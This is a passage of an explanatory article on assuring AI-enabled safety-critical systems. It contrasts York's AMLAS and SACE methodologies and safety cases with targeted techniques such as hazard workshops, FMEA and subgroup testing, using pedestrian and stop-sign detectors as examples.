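# Choosing between a full assurance methodology and targeted techniques for AI-enabled systems

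## What it means to assure an AI-enabled system

An AI-enabled system is a product or service with at least one AI component. The other parts are ordinary hardware and software, along with the people who operate or supervise them. Assuring such a system means producing justified confidence that it has a stated property, which might be fairness for a hiring tool and is mainly safety for cars, aircraft and medical devices.

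Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, describes assurance as gathering evidence and arranging it in a logical argument, so that whoever decides on a system's use knows how much confidence it deserves. Even so, assurance is not a guarantee. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the risks and communicating the findings.

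A developer who has to show that a system is safe can follow a complete methodology, from the first analysis of what could go wrong to a finished safety argument, or apply a few techniques to the worst risks. Both approaches use the same few terms.

### A camera that must detect pedestrians

Take a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera films the road, a machine-learning component looks for pedestrians in each frame, and other software decides whether to brake.

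A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the car approaching an occupied crossing without slowing down. A missed detection does not by itself create a hazard, because the detector may find the person in the next frame, a radar may pick up what the camera lost, or the driver may brake. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), the University of York's methodology for machine-learning components, therefore has developers trace how a component's failure would contribute to a hazard before they set any target for the model. The detector can be less reliable if there is a backup sensor or an attentive driver, but some of that allowance is lost if drivers come to trust the machine too much.

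A safety requirement is a testable condition that keeps the risk from a hazard acceptable. For example, Hawkins and colleagues require that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. A traffic engineer can work with this requirement, but nobody can train a neural network on it, because it refers to crossings and the network processes pixels. They therefore translate it into a requirement that every bounding box (the rectangle the detector draws around a person) be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. A detector that drew no boxes would pass that test, so a real project would need other requirements too.

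Where do the numbers come from? Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through a similar case with stop signs:

1. They start from how many signs a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles, and from how many signs a car meets over that distance.
2. They allow for the fact that the camera captures each sign in many frames, which gives the car several chances to notice it.
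3. They work out how far away the car must see the sign to stop comfortably at its top speed on a bad road.

The resulting requirement is to detect the stop sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A second requirement keeps false detections below 1% per frame, because a car that brakes for no reason could be hit from behind. These figures are illustrative and make sense only for a particular design. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate would still allow a false detection about every three seconds, which is tolerable only if the braking software requires detections in several frames before it acts.

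The operating context is the set of conditions in which the system has to work and for which the developer claims it is safe. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and damaged or partly hidden signs. Falling snow is not on the list, so a safety claim based on the list would not cover a snowstorm.

Evidence is anything that supports a claim, such as test results, reviews of the data, and records of who checked what. Dstl recommends also looking for unfavourable evidence, and suspects that a team that finds none has not looked hard enough.

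All of this comes together in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) explains the standard for acceptable safety in the UK's safety-critical industries, where operators must keep reducing risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That rule goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a coal board employee.

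### Setting out the argument

A safety case for the pedestrian detector could be very long, but its skeleton has three levels. This one is invented:

- **Claim:** the detector meets its safety requirements on city streets, by day and night, in dry weather and rain.
  - **Sub-claim:** these are the right requirements, given the hazards. *Evidence:* the hazard analysis, a review by braking experts, and simulations in which a detector that only just meets the requirements still avoids a collision.
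  - **Sub-claim:** the detector meets them on images it has never seen. *Evidence:* results on a separate test set, with night and rain scored on their own.
  - **Sub-claim:** the detector performs as well in the car as it did in the laboratory. *Evidence:* tests on the car's own computer.

When the argument is laid out like this, a reviewer can challenge a specific part of it. For example, they might object that the test set contains very few children at night. That would undermine the second sub-claim, and the layout makes it clear that the top claim would then be unsupported too.

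Engineers usually draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) Assurance Case Working Group, is the current definition. GSN has six main elements.

| Element | Shape | In the pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The detector meets its safety requirements |
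| Strategy (how sub-claims support a claim) | Parallelogram | Argue over the requirements, the test results and the installation |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Night-time test report |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | City streets, day and night, dry or rain |
| Assumption (a statement left without support) | Oval with an "A" | The hazard analysis found every credible hazard |
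| Justification (a reason for a choice) | Oval with a "J" | Why a test set of this size is large enough |

Lines with solid arrowheads run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach context, assumptions and justifications. The diagram may not contain loops, so no claim can support itself. A hollow diamond under a claim marks a branch still to be developed.

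GSN also allows for argument patterns, which are reusable templates with blanks in curly brackets. The top goal of the first AMLAS pattern opens with "{ML component}", which a team replaces with the name of its own detector. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, though Paterson and colleagues warn that using an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that GSN documents what the author asserts but does not make it true, so the reader still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

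### Why machine learning strains the older methods

With conventional software, engineers break down a statement of what the system should do into smaller, more exact requirements, until each one corresponds to a testable piece of design or code. Dstl calls this the flow-down of requirements. It supports assurance because, if the breakdown is sound and the pieces pass their tests, there is reason to trust the whole system.

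To build a system that recognises pedestrians, engineers collect images, have people label them, and train a model until its outputs match the labels closely enough. Nobody writes down a rule for recognising a pedestrian. Paterson and colleagues say that data sets take the place of the detailed specification, and Dstl adds that training data expresses requirements only partially. If the images include hardly any wheelchair users, the developers have in effect left wheelchair users out of the specification, and no document records the omission.

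Testing alone cannot assure an AI-enabled system, because it cannot cover every possible input. A single high-definition camera frame contains more than six million values, and nobody can list every scene a camera might record on an open road. Test results also may not hold after the system changes, so Dstl advises testing again after any change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a model that has to run on a small computer in the vehicle, using a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely. The model may perform worse than it did during development, and only new tests on the vehicle's hardware will show whether it still meets its requirements.

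Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, say that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning. Paterson and colleagues go further and say that the established methods for software components do not apply, though this claim does not extend to the analysis of the car as a whole. Engineers still identify hazards and set system-level requirements much as they did before, and AMLAS starts from those results.

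### From reactors to machine learning

Safety cases developed in Britain, mostly after disasters. They suited a shift in regulation from detailed rules that firms had to obey to goals that firms had to show they had met. The nuclear industry was first to require them, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and its 1965 revision, which required operators to hold a licence and produce a safety case. The Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 led to the same requirement for offshore oil. Regulations extended it to the railways in 1994, after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail accident, while privatisation was splitting the network among many companies. Defence procurement adopted the requirement in 1996.

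Aviation is an exception. Air-traffic control uses safety cases, but aircraft certification does not require them, and flying is still extremely safe. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six industries and found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it in people's heads. That reason is sensible, but it means the record of older industries supports a full methodology less strongly than it first appears.

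Tim Kelly gave the safety case its modern form in the late 1990s, according to *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022). Carmakers now need one to comply with ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and UL 4600 prescribes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must contain. AMLAS extended the idea to machine learning in 2021. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, shows how to build an assurance argument for an object detector under that specification.

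Since 2024 the term has also spread to the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute researches them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that much of this work is an attempt to justify a model's release after its developers have finished building it. In the older industries, a safety case begins with the design and lasts until the system is retired. They give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because they flew successfully in tests. Habli also helped develop AMLAS, so the objection favours an approach he has worked on, but the distinction is real and bears directly on the developer's choice between a full methodology and targeted techniques.

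### The choice, and what presses on it

A full methodology is a defined sequence of assurance activities that covers the whole development of a component or system and ends in a safety case. York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme publishes two. AMLAS has six stages and covers the machine-learning component. Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), which has eight stages according to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), covers the whole autonomous system. Using AMLAS alone might assure a car's object detector, for example, but not the whole car, so Paterson and colleagues say it must be combined with SACE or industry-specific guidance.

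*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system, reports an output of 34 artefacts, meaning documents, data sets, models and results. AMLAS is a full methodology because of how these artefacts connect. Each stage uses artefacts from earlier stages and ends by producing part of the written argument, and after a failed test the team may have to return to its data or even its requirements.

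A targeted technique is a single assurance activity done without the rest of the sequence, such as a hazard workshop, a robustness test on foggy images, a bias audit, or a runtime monitor that triggers a safe response when the detector crosses a limit on the road. Teams that follow AMLAS also run robustness tests, so the two approaches overlap a good deal in daily work. But a fog test done on its own has no written link to a hazard, so someone has to decide separately whether fog was the right thing to worry about.

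Cost and a shortage of skills limit this choice for most developers. More assurance takes more evidence, and Dstl notes that more evidence costs more. Even a modest check, such as having several people label the same images, multiplies the labour. Hawkins and colleagues expect their users to have a basic grasp of machine learning, safety engineering and autonomous systems, and a small company may not have staff who cover all three.

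Limited access to a system can rule out a full assurance methodology before budget does. A firm that buys its detector from a supplier, or uses a model only over the internet, may never see the training data that a full methodology would require it to examine. The approach in The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* faces this problem even with a government as the customer, because it depends on suppliers who may be reluctant to share all the relevant information. It also needs a wide range of expertise.

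Timing also matters, because AMLAS activities run alongside development and produce records of why the team chose its requirements and how it gathered its data. A team that starts AMLAS with a finished model can still test it thoroughly, but it will have to reconstruct those records from memory or redo part of the work.

Developers who believe that partial assurance leaves unexamined gaps can adopt the whole methodology. Others can use selected techniques where the danger is greatest, on the view that limited effort does the most good there. A third option is to scale the effort to the risk. Dstl ties the level of assurance to the likelihood and consequences of failure, and to how many copies of a system will run and for how long. The UK government similarly says that low-risk uses can rely on a few techniques, while high-risk uses need a stronger combination.

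## The case for a full methodology: how AMLAS and SACE work

The main argument for adopting a whole methodology is that its parts depend on one another. This is easiest to see by following one component from start to finish, as Paterson and colleagues do with their stop-sign detector. Their project and its numbers are illustrative, but a real team would face the same decisions.

At the end of each of the six AMLAS stages, the team fills in an argument pattern with references to the artefacts it has just produced. The completed patterns together form the safety case for the component.

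| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's requirements | Requirements for the model; results of checking them | The model's requirements are a valid translation of the component's |
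| 3. Data management | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The team developed the model adequately |
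| 5. Model verification | The model and its requirements; verification data | Verification results; a justification of the verification data | The model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system and its environment | A log of assumptions; a report on the hardware and software; integration test results | The component still meets its requirements inside the system |

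### From the road to the training data

In scoping, engineers start with requirements on the whole vehicle, such as obeying every traffic sign, and work out which part of them the detector must meet. This stage produces the requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and the 1% limit on false detections. Paterson and colleagues also require the detector to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. If the detector misplaces a sign meant only for traffic leaving a motorway at the next junction, the car may stop on the main carriageway. None of these requirements refers to machine learning, so they would apply equally to a detector built another way.

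The scoping argument also records the assumption that the safety process for the whole car has identified the right requirements for the detector, and AMLAS does not test this assumption.

In the next stage, the team turns the component's requirements into ones that it can train and test a model against. These must include at least one for performance and one for robustness, which means that the model keeps working when conditions differ somewhat from those in its training data. For performance, Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how closely its boxes overlap the true ones.

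Translating a component's safety requirements into requirements for its model is difficult. A detector that missed the sign in 8% of frames and never raised a false alarm could score about 0.92, which would meet the model's requirement but violate the component's, since the component may miss only 5%. Position poses a similar difficulty. Paterson and colleagues propose using distances measured from the images to show that a box with too little overlap is also more than 1.2 metres out. For safety, a team would also need to show that every box more than 1.2 metres out has too little overlap. In the original AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues warn that a model judged on one measure is likely to pass its tests and still behave in unintended ways. AMLAS therefore includes a separate activity for validating the requirements, in which domain experts review them or engineers simulate a system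 that meets them and observe the results. Paterson and colleagues still consider choosing precise metrics an open problem.

For robustness, the score has to stay at 0.90 or above across a list of conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four settings each, and ambient light, damage to the sign and the share of the sign that is hidden have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations.

The team then decides what data could produce such a model. AMLAS has four headings for this decision, and the stop-sign project has problems under each.

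| Property of the data | Example requirement | What the team found and did |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (does it match the place of use?) | All signs must be ones found on UK roads | The images came from Germany, so the team had to remove those with irrelevant signs |
| Accuracy (are the labels right?) | Each box must enclose the whole sign, including any hidden part | People drew the boxes by hand, so the team trained them and checked a random sample |
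| Balance (are there enough examples of each kind?) | Equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code | Wildlife warnings were rare, so the team merged them into one class; it also dropped surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness (does it cover the conditions?) | Images of every viable combination of the listed conditions | There was too little heavy rain, so the team added synthetic images |

Some of these fixes are compromises. After the merger, the detector can no longer tell one wildlife warning from another, which hardly matters for stopping at junctions but might matter for other uses. The team also used images from a different camera than the car's, and justifies this by noting that the two cameras have the same resolution and comparable performance. AMLAS allows such compromises if the team records the reasons so that others can challenge them.

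Hawkins and colleagues give two real examples of why data matters. DeepMind built a model to predict acute kidney failure from records in which 93.6% of the patients were men, although hospitals would use it for women too. In a study of retinal scans, one model made 30% fewer errors with labels that specialists had settled by adjudication than with labels chosen by majority vote.

The data stage produces three separate datasets. Developers train and tune the model on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data, but they never see the verification data.

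### Training the model, then trying to break it

Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, as the model and start from weights that an earlier team trained for an autonomous truck. Training involves chance, so repeated runs give different models, and several of them meet the requirements. The team picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections, after considering what the car would do in each case. It records the choice of model, the training methods and the reasons in a development log. Three of the claims at this stage are that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were appropriate. The log is the only evidence for these claims, so their support depends on how well the developers kept it.

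Verifiers need a different attitude from developers. Hawkins and colleagues want verifiers to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and not to share their findings with the developers. A developer who knows which images are in the test can train a model to handle those images while it still fails on similar ones. How separate the two groups should be depends on the danger. Some projects may need only separate data sets, while others may need separate teams or organisations.

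For the stop-sign detector, the verifiers collect images from the extremes of each condition, along with combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Fog worries them most because of the car's sensors, and they want to show that the detector copes with it at least as well as a highly competent driver. The test has three steps:

1. They add fog to the verification images in increasing amounts, with a number for each level.
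2. They calculate the model's score at each level. In the illustrative results, the score falls as the fog thickens and drops below 0.90 once the level passes 0.5.
3. They compare 0.5 with the thickest fog the car should meet in normal operation. If the real fog is thinner, they can argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement.

DeepCert, the tool Paterson and colleagues use, can also prove mathematically that fog below a certain level will not change how the model classifies any image in the verification set. This proof is stronger than a test result, but it covers only those images and only fog as the tool models it. Paterson and colleagues add that such formal proofs do not yet scale to the large networks common in industry.

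The comparison with real fog is the hard part, because someone has to work out what visibility in metres a level of 0.5 corresponds to. Hawkins and colleagues make the same point about rain. A user who knows that a network tolerates a change of less than 0.06 in its pixel values still knows little about how it will perform in a downpour.

All these results come from tests on the developers' machines. The car's computer needs a lighter software library, TensorFlow Lite, and the converted model differs slightly from the one that passed the fog test. The team therefore repeats the verification on the car's hardware and checks the results against the original requirements for detection rate, false detections and position.

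Deployment is also the stage of AMLAS that has changed most. The 2021 guidance has 17 activities, three of them in this stage: integrating the model, testing the integration and writing the argument. The 2025 version has 18. Instead of the integration activity, the team now records every assumption about the hardware, software and expected inputs, and checks that the real platform matches them. Paterson and colleagues also put more emphasis on monitoring after release. Some of this happens while the car is driving, and a failure to meet a requirement should trigger a switch to another component or a safer mode. The rest happens offline, where people watch for changes in the wider setting that might make the requirements out of date.

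The older version is more explicit about tolerating the model's errors. Hawkins and colleagues have teams predict these errors, log them, and design the rest of the system to handle them. For example, people do not vanish, so if a pedestrian disappears from the detector's output for a few frames, the car can assume that the person is still there.

### Going back a stage

Most teams will go through the six stages more than once. If internal tests show that the detector does badly in bright sunlight, the developers return to the data stage and collect more sunny images. If verification reveals a condition that nobody listed, the team may have to add it to the robustness requirements, gather data for it and retrain the model. Every later update to the model also goes through the deployment stage. Sometimes the team must revisit the hazards themselves, as happened when clinical use of a prostate-cancer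 support tool revealed hazardous conditions that its designers had not identified.

These loops conflict with keeping the verification data secret. Developers need to know why a model failed, but the more they learn about the images it failed on, the less a second pass on the same images proves. A sensible compromise is to tell them the condition, such as fog with a half-hidden sign, and to test the next model on fresh examples. Each retest then needs more data, which a team should allow for when planning the work.

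### SACE: from an idea to a set of requirements

AMLAS needs requirements as an input, and SACE is York's method for producing them for an autonomous system. Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) published the original as *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. The current version, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), has eight stages and 31 activities, and differs from the original mainly in the last stage. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, as in AMLAS. Its recurring examples include a robot that delivers small packages around an office.

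The team first defines the operating context, which covers what the robot will do on its own (a person will load and unload packages), where it will work, and what situations it will meet there. The description must be detailed enough to distinguish translucent walls, which some laser sensors cannot detect, from other walls, but not so detailed that it produces too many combinations to analyse. The team then supports the claim that this context is complete and correct with evidence from expert reviews, simulations and comparison with field data.

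Next come the hazardous scenarios. The team finds each point at which the robot has to make a decision. It then works through the combinations of what is really there, what the robot believes is there, and what the robot could do. Suppose there is an object in its path:

- The robot has not noticed the object and carries on. It hits the object.
- The robot has noticed the object and carries on anyway. It hits the object.
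- The robot has noticed the object and goes around it. This is safe.
- The robot has noticed the object, stops and waits. It may now be blocking the corridor.

A perfect object detector would prevent only the first of these collisions. In the guide's medical example of the same problem, an insulin pump correctly detects that a patient's blood sugar has risen but decides not to change the dose.

The third stage produces the safe operating concept, a set of rules for the behaviour of the whole system, written so that an outsider could check them. One rule requires the robot to give an audible warning if a person is present while it is moving. The concept may also include a reduced operating domain, which sets tighter limits after something has gone wrong. For example, a shuttle bus that loses its long-range sensors may continue at low speed to a place where its passengers can get off.

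The team needs a definition of "sufficiently safe" to write these rules, but SACE does not provide one. SACE describes how the UK's Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. No answer won a majority.

The team repeats the next three stages at every level of the design, from the whole system through its main parts to individual components. At each level, it breaks down the safety requirements, creates a design that can meet them, and looks for hazardous failures that the design introduces. At the requirements stage, the team claims that nothing important was lost between one level and the next. At the design stage, it has to consider backup components, recovery from faults and runtime monitors. A backup helps only if it differs from the original,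 because sunlight that blinds one camera will also blind an identical one.

The engineers can find new failures using HAZOP, an established technique in which a group applies prompt words to each part of a design. For an object detector, "more" might mean seeing two people where there is one, and "part of" might mean seeing only half of an obstacle. Hawkins and colleagues suggest additional prompts for autonomous systems, such as "erroneous but credible" information. In the office, this analysis shows that the robot's detector may miss translucent walls, and the remedy is to add a different type of sensor.

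The seventh stage deals with the system outside its operating context. A farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow may be unable to detect when sleet has become snow. Its designers have to show that it will detect the boundary of its operating context, cross it safely, and have a strategy for reducing the risk on the other side. The boundary often has to be approximate. A car might use the fast setting of its automatic wipers as the limit on rainfall, which is acceptable if the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the true limit. Handing control to a person is a common strategy, but one experiment found that drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over, during which a car travelling at 70 miles per hour covers about 1.1 kilometres.

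Finally, the team verifies the system against the safety requirements at each level. It chooses a mix of physical tests, simulation and formal proof, explains why that mix is enough, and keeps a log of what it did. Testing the real system gives the most relevant evidence but can cover only a sample of situations. Simulation can cover more, including those too dangerous to stage, as long as the team can show that the simulator resembles the real world. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal proof cautiously and combining it with testing.

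### How the two connect

When SACE's breakdown of requirements reaches a component that uses machine learning, the team can switch to AMLAS. The whole chain for the stop sign might look like the one below, where the first three links are invented to fit SACE's format and the others come from Paterson and colleagues.

1. **Hazardous scenario:** the car approaches a junction with a stop sign on its route and decides to continue at the same speed.
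2. **Safe operating concept:** when there is a stop sign on its route, the car shall stop before the junction.
3. **Requirement on the perception system:** it shall report the sign early enough for the car to stop comfortably.
4. **Requirement on the detector:** it shall detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
5. **Requirement on the model:** its mean average precision shall be at least 0.90 in all the listed conditions.
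6. **Requirement on the data:** they shall include every viable combination of those conditions.
7. **Test:** the score stays above 0.90 until the fog level passes 0.5.

AMLAS takes over at the fourth link. SACE also supplies two of the descriptions AMLAS needs. Its operating domain model describes the environment, and its design describes the system. The finished safety case for the detector then becomes evidence in the safety case for the car.

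Requirements can change once models have been tested. If no model reaches 95%, the engineers may add a map of known stop signs or a second sensor, and then lower the detector's target. Only the people responsible for the whole car can make that decision, because only they can tell whether the new design is still safe.

A team that uses AMLAS alone can produce a safety case for its detector, but the case will start from an unsupported assumption. The team will not know whether 95% is the right figure. It will also have no analysis of what the car does with a correct detection and no plan for when the car leaves its operating context. SACE is one way to fill these gaps. Paterson and colleagues also mention ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design falls short.

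AMLAS and SACE together do not cover everything. SACE deals only with hazards that come from autonomy, so the ordinary safety process would cover a battery fire in the office robot. SACE also leaves out safety management after release, groups of collaborating robots, and legal and ethical questions.

### Why use the whole

The fog test is a good way to judge the case for completeness, because it is the kind of test that a developer could easily run alone. Its result was that the score stays above 0.90 up to a fog level of 0.5. To conclude from this that the car is safe in fog, a developer needs several other things:

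- a reason to think that 0.90 is high enough, which comes from the hazard analysis and the two sets of requirements
- an estimate of how thick the fog will get, which comes from the description of the operating context
- confidence that the developers did not train on the test images, which comes from keeping the verification data separate
- proof that the result holds on the car's own computer, which comes from the deployment stage

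If any of these is missing, the number is still correct, but nobody can say what it means for safety. This is the strongest argument for a full methodology, and it holds even if AMLAS's tests are no better than anyone else's. A skilled engineer might supply the missing pieces without following AMLAS, but would be doing much of the same work with less help remembering it all.

Traceability also helps when something changes. If the carmaker switches to a cheaper camera, the team can follow the links from the camera to the data requirement that mentions it, and from there to the tests it has to repeat. Without the links, the team has to repeat every test or guess which ones to repeat. An engineer who wants to drop an expensive test can also follow the links back to see which claim would lose its support and which hazard that claim concerns.

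Writing down an assumption lets people notice when it stops being true. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that its developers trained for daylight. If only the developers know about that assumption, someone may drive the car at night. Recording it lets others add a light sensor and a rule that the car hands control back to the driver at dusk.

The patterns give a team a ready-made structure for its argument. Paterson and colleagues object that earlier templates for machine learning safety cases did not explain how to connect the argument to development work. In AMLAS, each blank in a pattern corresponds to a named artefact, and each artefact to an activity that produces it. A team can therefore see during the project what evidence it still lacks.

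The same structure makes the result easier for outsiders to review. Both guides mark their compulsory elements with the word "shall", and SACE names reviewers and safety assessors among its intended readers. An assessor can ask for the artefact for each element and judge whether it is good enough. With a folder of unconnected test reports, the assessor would first have to work out what the developer was trying to prove.

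York's researchers make a stronger claim in the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021), warning that nobody can assure a system's safety without explicitly and systematically establishing confidence in its machine learning. They developed the methodology, so their view is unsurprising. Paterson and colleagues say more cautiously that published applications, in areas such as wildfire detection and sepsis treatment, provide some evidence that AMLAS is workable, and that their own evaluation is still under way. The case for the full methodology therefore rests on reasoning about how evidence fits together, since nobody has yet compared the safety of systems built with and without AMLAS.

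### What a team needs before it starts

The most important entry condition is a working safety process for the whole system. Before a team applies AMLAS, that process must have identified the hazards, assessed the risks, worked out how a wrong model output could contribute to harm, and decided how much risk is acceptable.

SACE similarly requires an existing safety process to build on, even though its guidance starts from the first concept of a system. That process can take any form, as long as it sets requirements at several levels of the design, links each level to the one above, assigns the requirements to components, and verifies them as the parts come together. It must also look for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once. An aircraft manufacturer will already have all this, but a start-up that has only made software may have none of it and would have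 to develop it before SACE could help.

Each user of AMLAS should have at least a basic grasp of safety engineering, machine learning and autonomous systems, and the work also requires several kinds of specialist. Paterson and colleagues expect safety engineers and machine-learning developers to describe the operating environment together, because each group may otherwise make assumptions that the other knows to be false. Domain experts have to judge which conditions are realistic. Someone outside the development team has to do the verification, which may be the hardest requirement for a team of four to meet.

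The component must also use a suitable kind of machine learning. Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) that finishes before release. They think parts of it, particularly the stages on requirements and data, may also help with other kinds of machine learning. Paterson and colleagues say their work is not primarily about generative models such as large language models.

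The University of York publishes both methodologies free of charge. AMLAS is on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and SACE is on the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's page *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. The AMLAS page also offers a prototype tool for Microsoft Visio, from 2022, that guides a team through the activities, tracks progress and assembles the safety case from the artefacts the team enters. For people who lack the background, York teaches a master's module called Advanced Topics in Safety, which the university's *FRAM for autonomous systems* describes as the only one dedicated to the safety assurance of autonomous systems.

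## The case for targeted techniques: what each one shows

A four-person company that buys its model from a supplier cannot meet most of the entry conditions for AMLAS and SACE, but it could hold a hazard workshop this week and test the model next week.

The best argument for using targeted techniques at a small company is that a team that would never finish a safety case will realistically run either a few good tests or none. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that most AI guidance assumes abundant resources, and admits that its own comprehensive guides are probably too burdensome for small firms. It warns that these firms may either go without AI or adopt it without adequate protection.

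Targeted techniques also give results early. A subgroup test can reveal a weakness within days, while the design is still easy to change. A team following AMLAS does not test a model until the fourth stage.

Many of the techniques also work on models bought from a supplier. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) distinguishes white-box techniques, which need the source code or a model of the system, from black-box techniques, which need only its inputs and outputs. A customer who uses a model over the internet can run black-box tests without the supplier's help.

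Finally, a team may already know its worst risk. The maker of a chatbot for children can tell without a six-stage analysis that it should test for self-harm content, and it can put most of its effort into that testing. This works as long as the risks it knows about are the main ones.

The drawback is that each technique supports only a narrow claim.

| Technique | Input and skills it needs | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
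|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard workshop | A description of the system and its use; a facilitator and people who know the technology, the work and the users | Informed people looked for hazards, and these are the ones they found | They found every hazard |
| Subgroup tests | Labelled data the model has not seen, with the group recorded; data analysis | The model meets its target for each listed group, on data like these | It meets the target for groups nobody listed |
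| Robustness tests | Test data and software to alter them; knowledge of real conditions | Performance holds up under these changes, up to these levels | It holds up under other changes |
| Red teaming | Access to the product and a definition of the harm; persistence and knowledge of the subject | The product has these weaknesses | It has no others |
| Runtime monitor with a fallback | Live measurements, limits and a safe alternative; software engineering and operational experience | The system switches to the fallback when a measurement crosses its limit | Every dangerous error crosses a limit |
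| Model or system card | Test results and facts about the data and intended use; clear writing | The developer has disclosed these uses, results and limitations | The product is safe, or the card is accurate |
| Staged release with an incident log | A small group of users and a way to stop; support staff and someone with authority to halt the release | These incidents occurred among this many users in this period | Rarer harms will not appear later |

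### A hazard workshop

The workshop should come first, because the team needs its list of hazards to decide what to test.

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) came from the chemical industry. According to ASEMS Online's *SWIFT*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, it combines checklists with brainstorming. A facilitator collects "what if?" questions from past incidents, standards and checklists, and the group works through them. For a pedestrian detector, one question might be "What if the person is pushing a bicycle?"

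eHealth Ireland's *Digital Health Clinical Safety Overview* recommends SWIFT for health technology, with clinicians, administrators, technical staff and a patient in the group. They log each hazard with its cause and the harm it could do. In one example, a bad blood-pressure cuff leads to a device failure, and staff miss that a patient is getting worse. eHealth Ireland's *Digital Clinical Safety Hazard Assessment Guide* then has the team review the log after a wider consultation, which lets people who were not in the room add to it.

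A team can use SWIFT on its own or, as Interoperable Europe's *Final validation workshop preparation* suggests, as a first step that makes a bottom-up method more efficient. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a bottom-up method, and *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes it in a catalogue of risk strategies for systems built on language models. It has four steps:

1. List the system's components.
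2. Ask how each one could fail.
3. Trace what each failure would do to the whole system.
4. Decide which failures to deal with first, and who will do it.

Many teams rank failures by scoring each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the three scores. With a trained model, the likelihood score is usually a guess.

People can quickly pick up the idea of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In interviews for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), researchers introduced it to machine-learning practitioners in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example. Doing FMEA well is harder because it requires knowing how the real system fits together. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that AI companies with no structured method start by trying a more demanding technique, systems-theoretic process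 analysis (STPA), in a narrow area. STPA examines how people and software control one another, and someone who already works in system safety can learn it in a few weeks.

### Tests on subgroups

To run a subgroup test, the team chooses groups that matter for safety, sets aside labelled data that the model has never seen, and scores the model separately on each group. A customer testing a supplier's model should collect fresh data, because the supplier may have trained the model on any public data set.

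In a hypothetical example, a detector has to find 95% of pedestrians, and the team tests it on images of 10,000 people.

| | Day | Night | Day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 6,534 of 6,600 (99%) | 2,328 of 2,400 (97%) | 8,862 of 9,000 (98.5%) |
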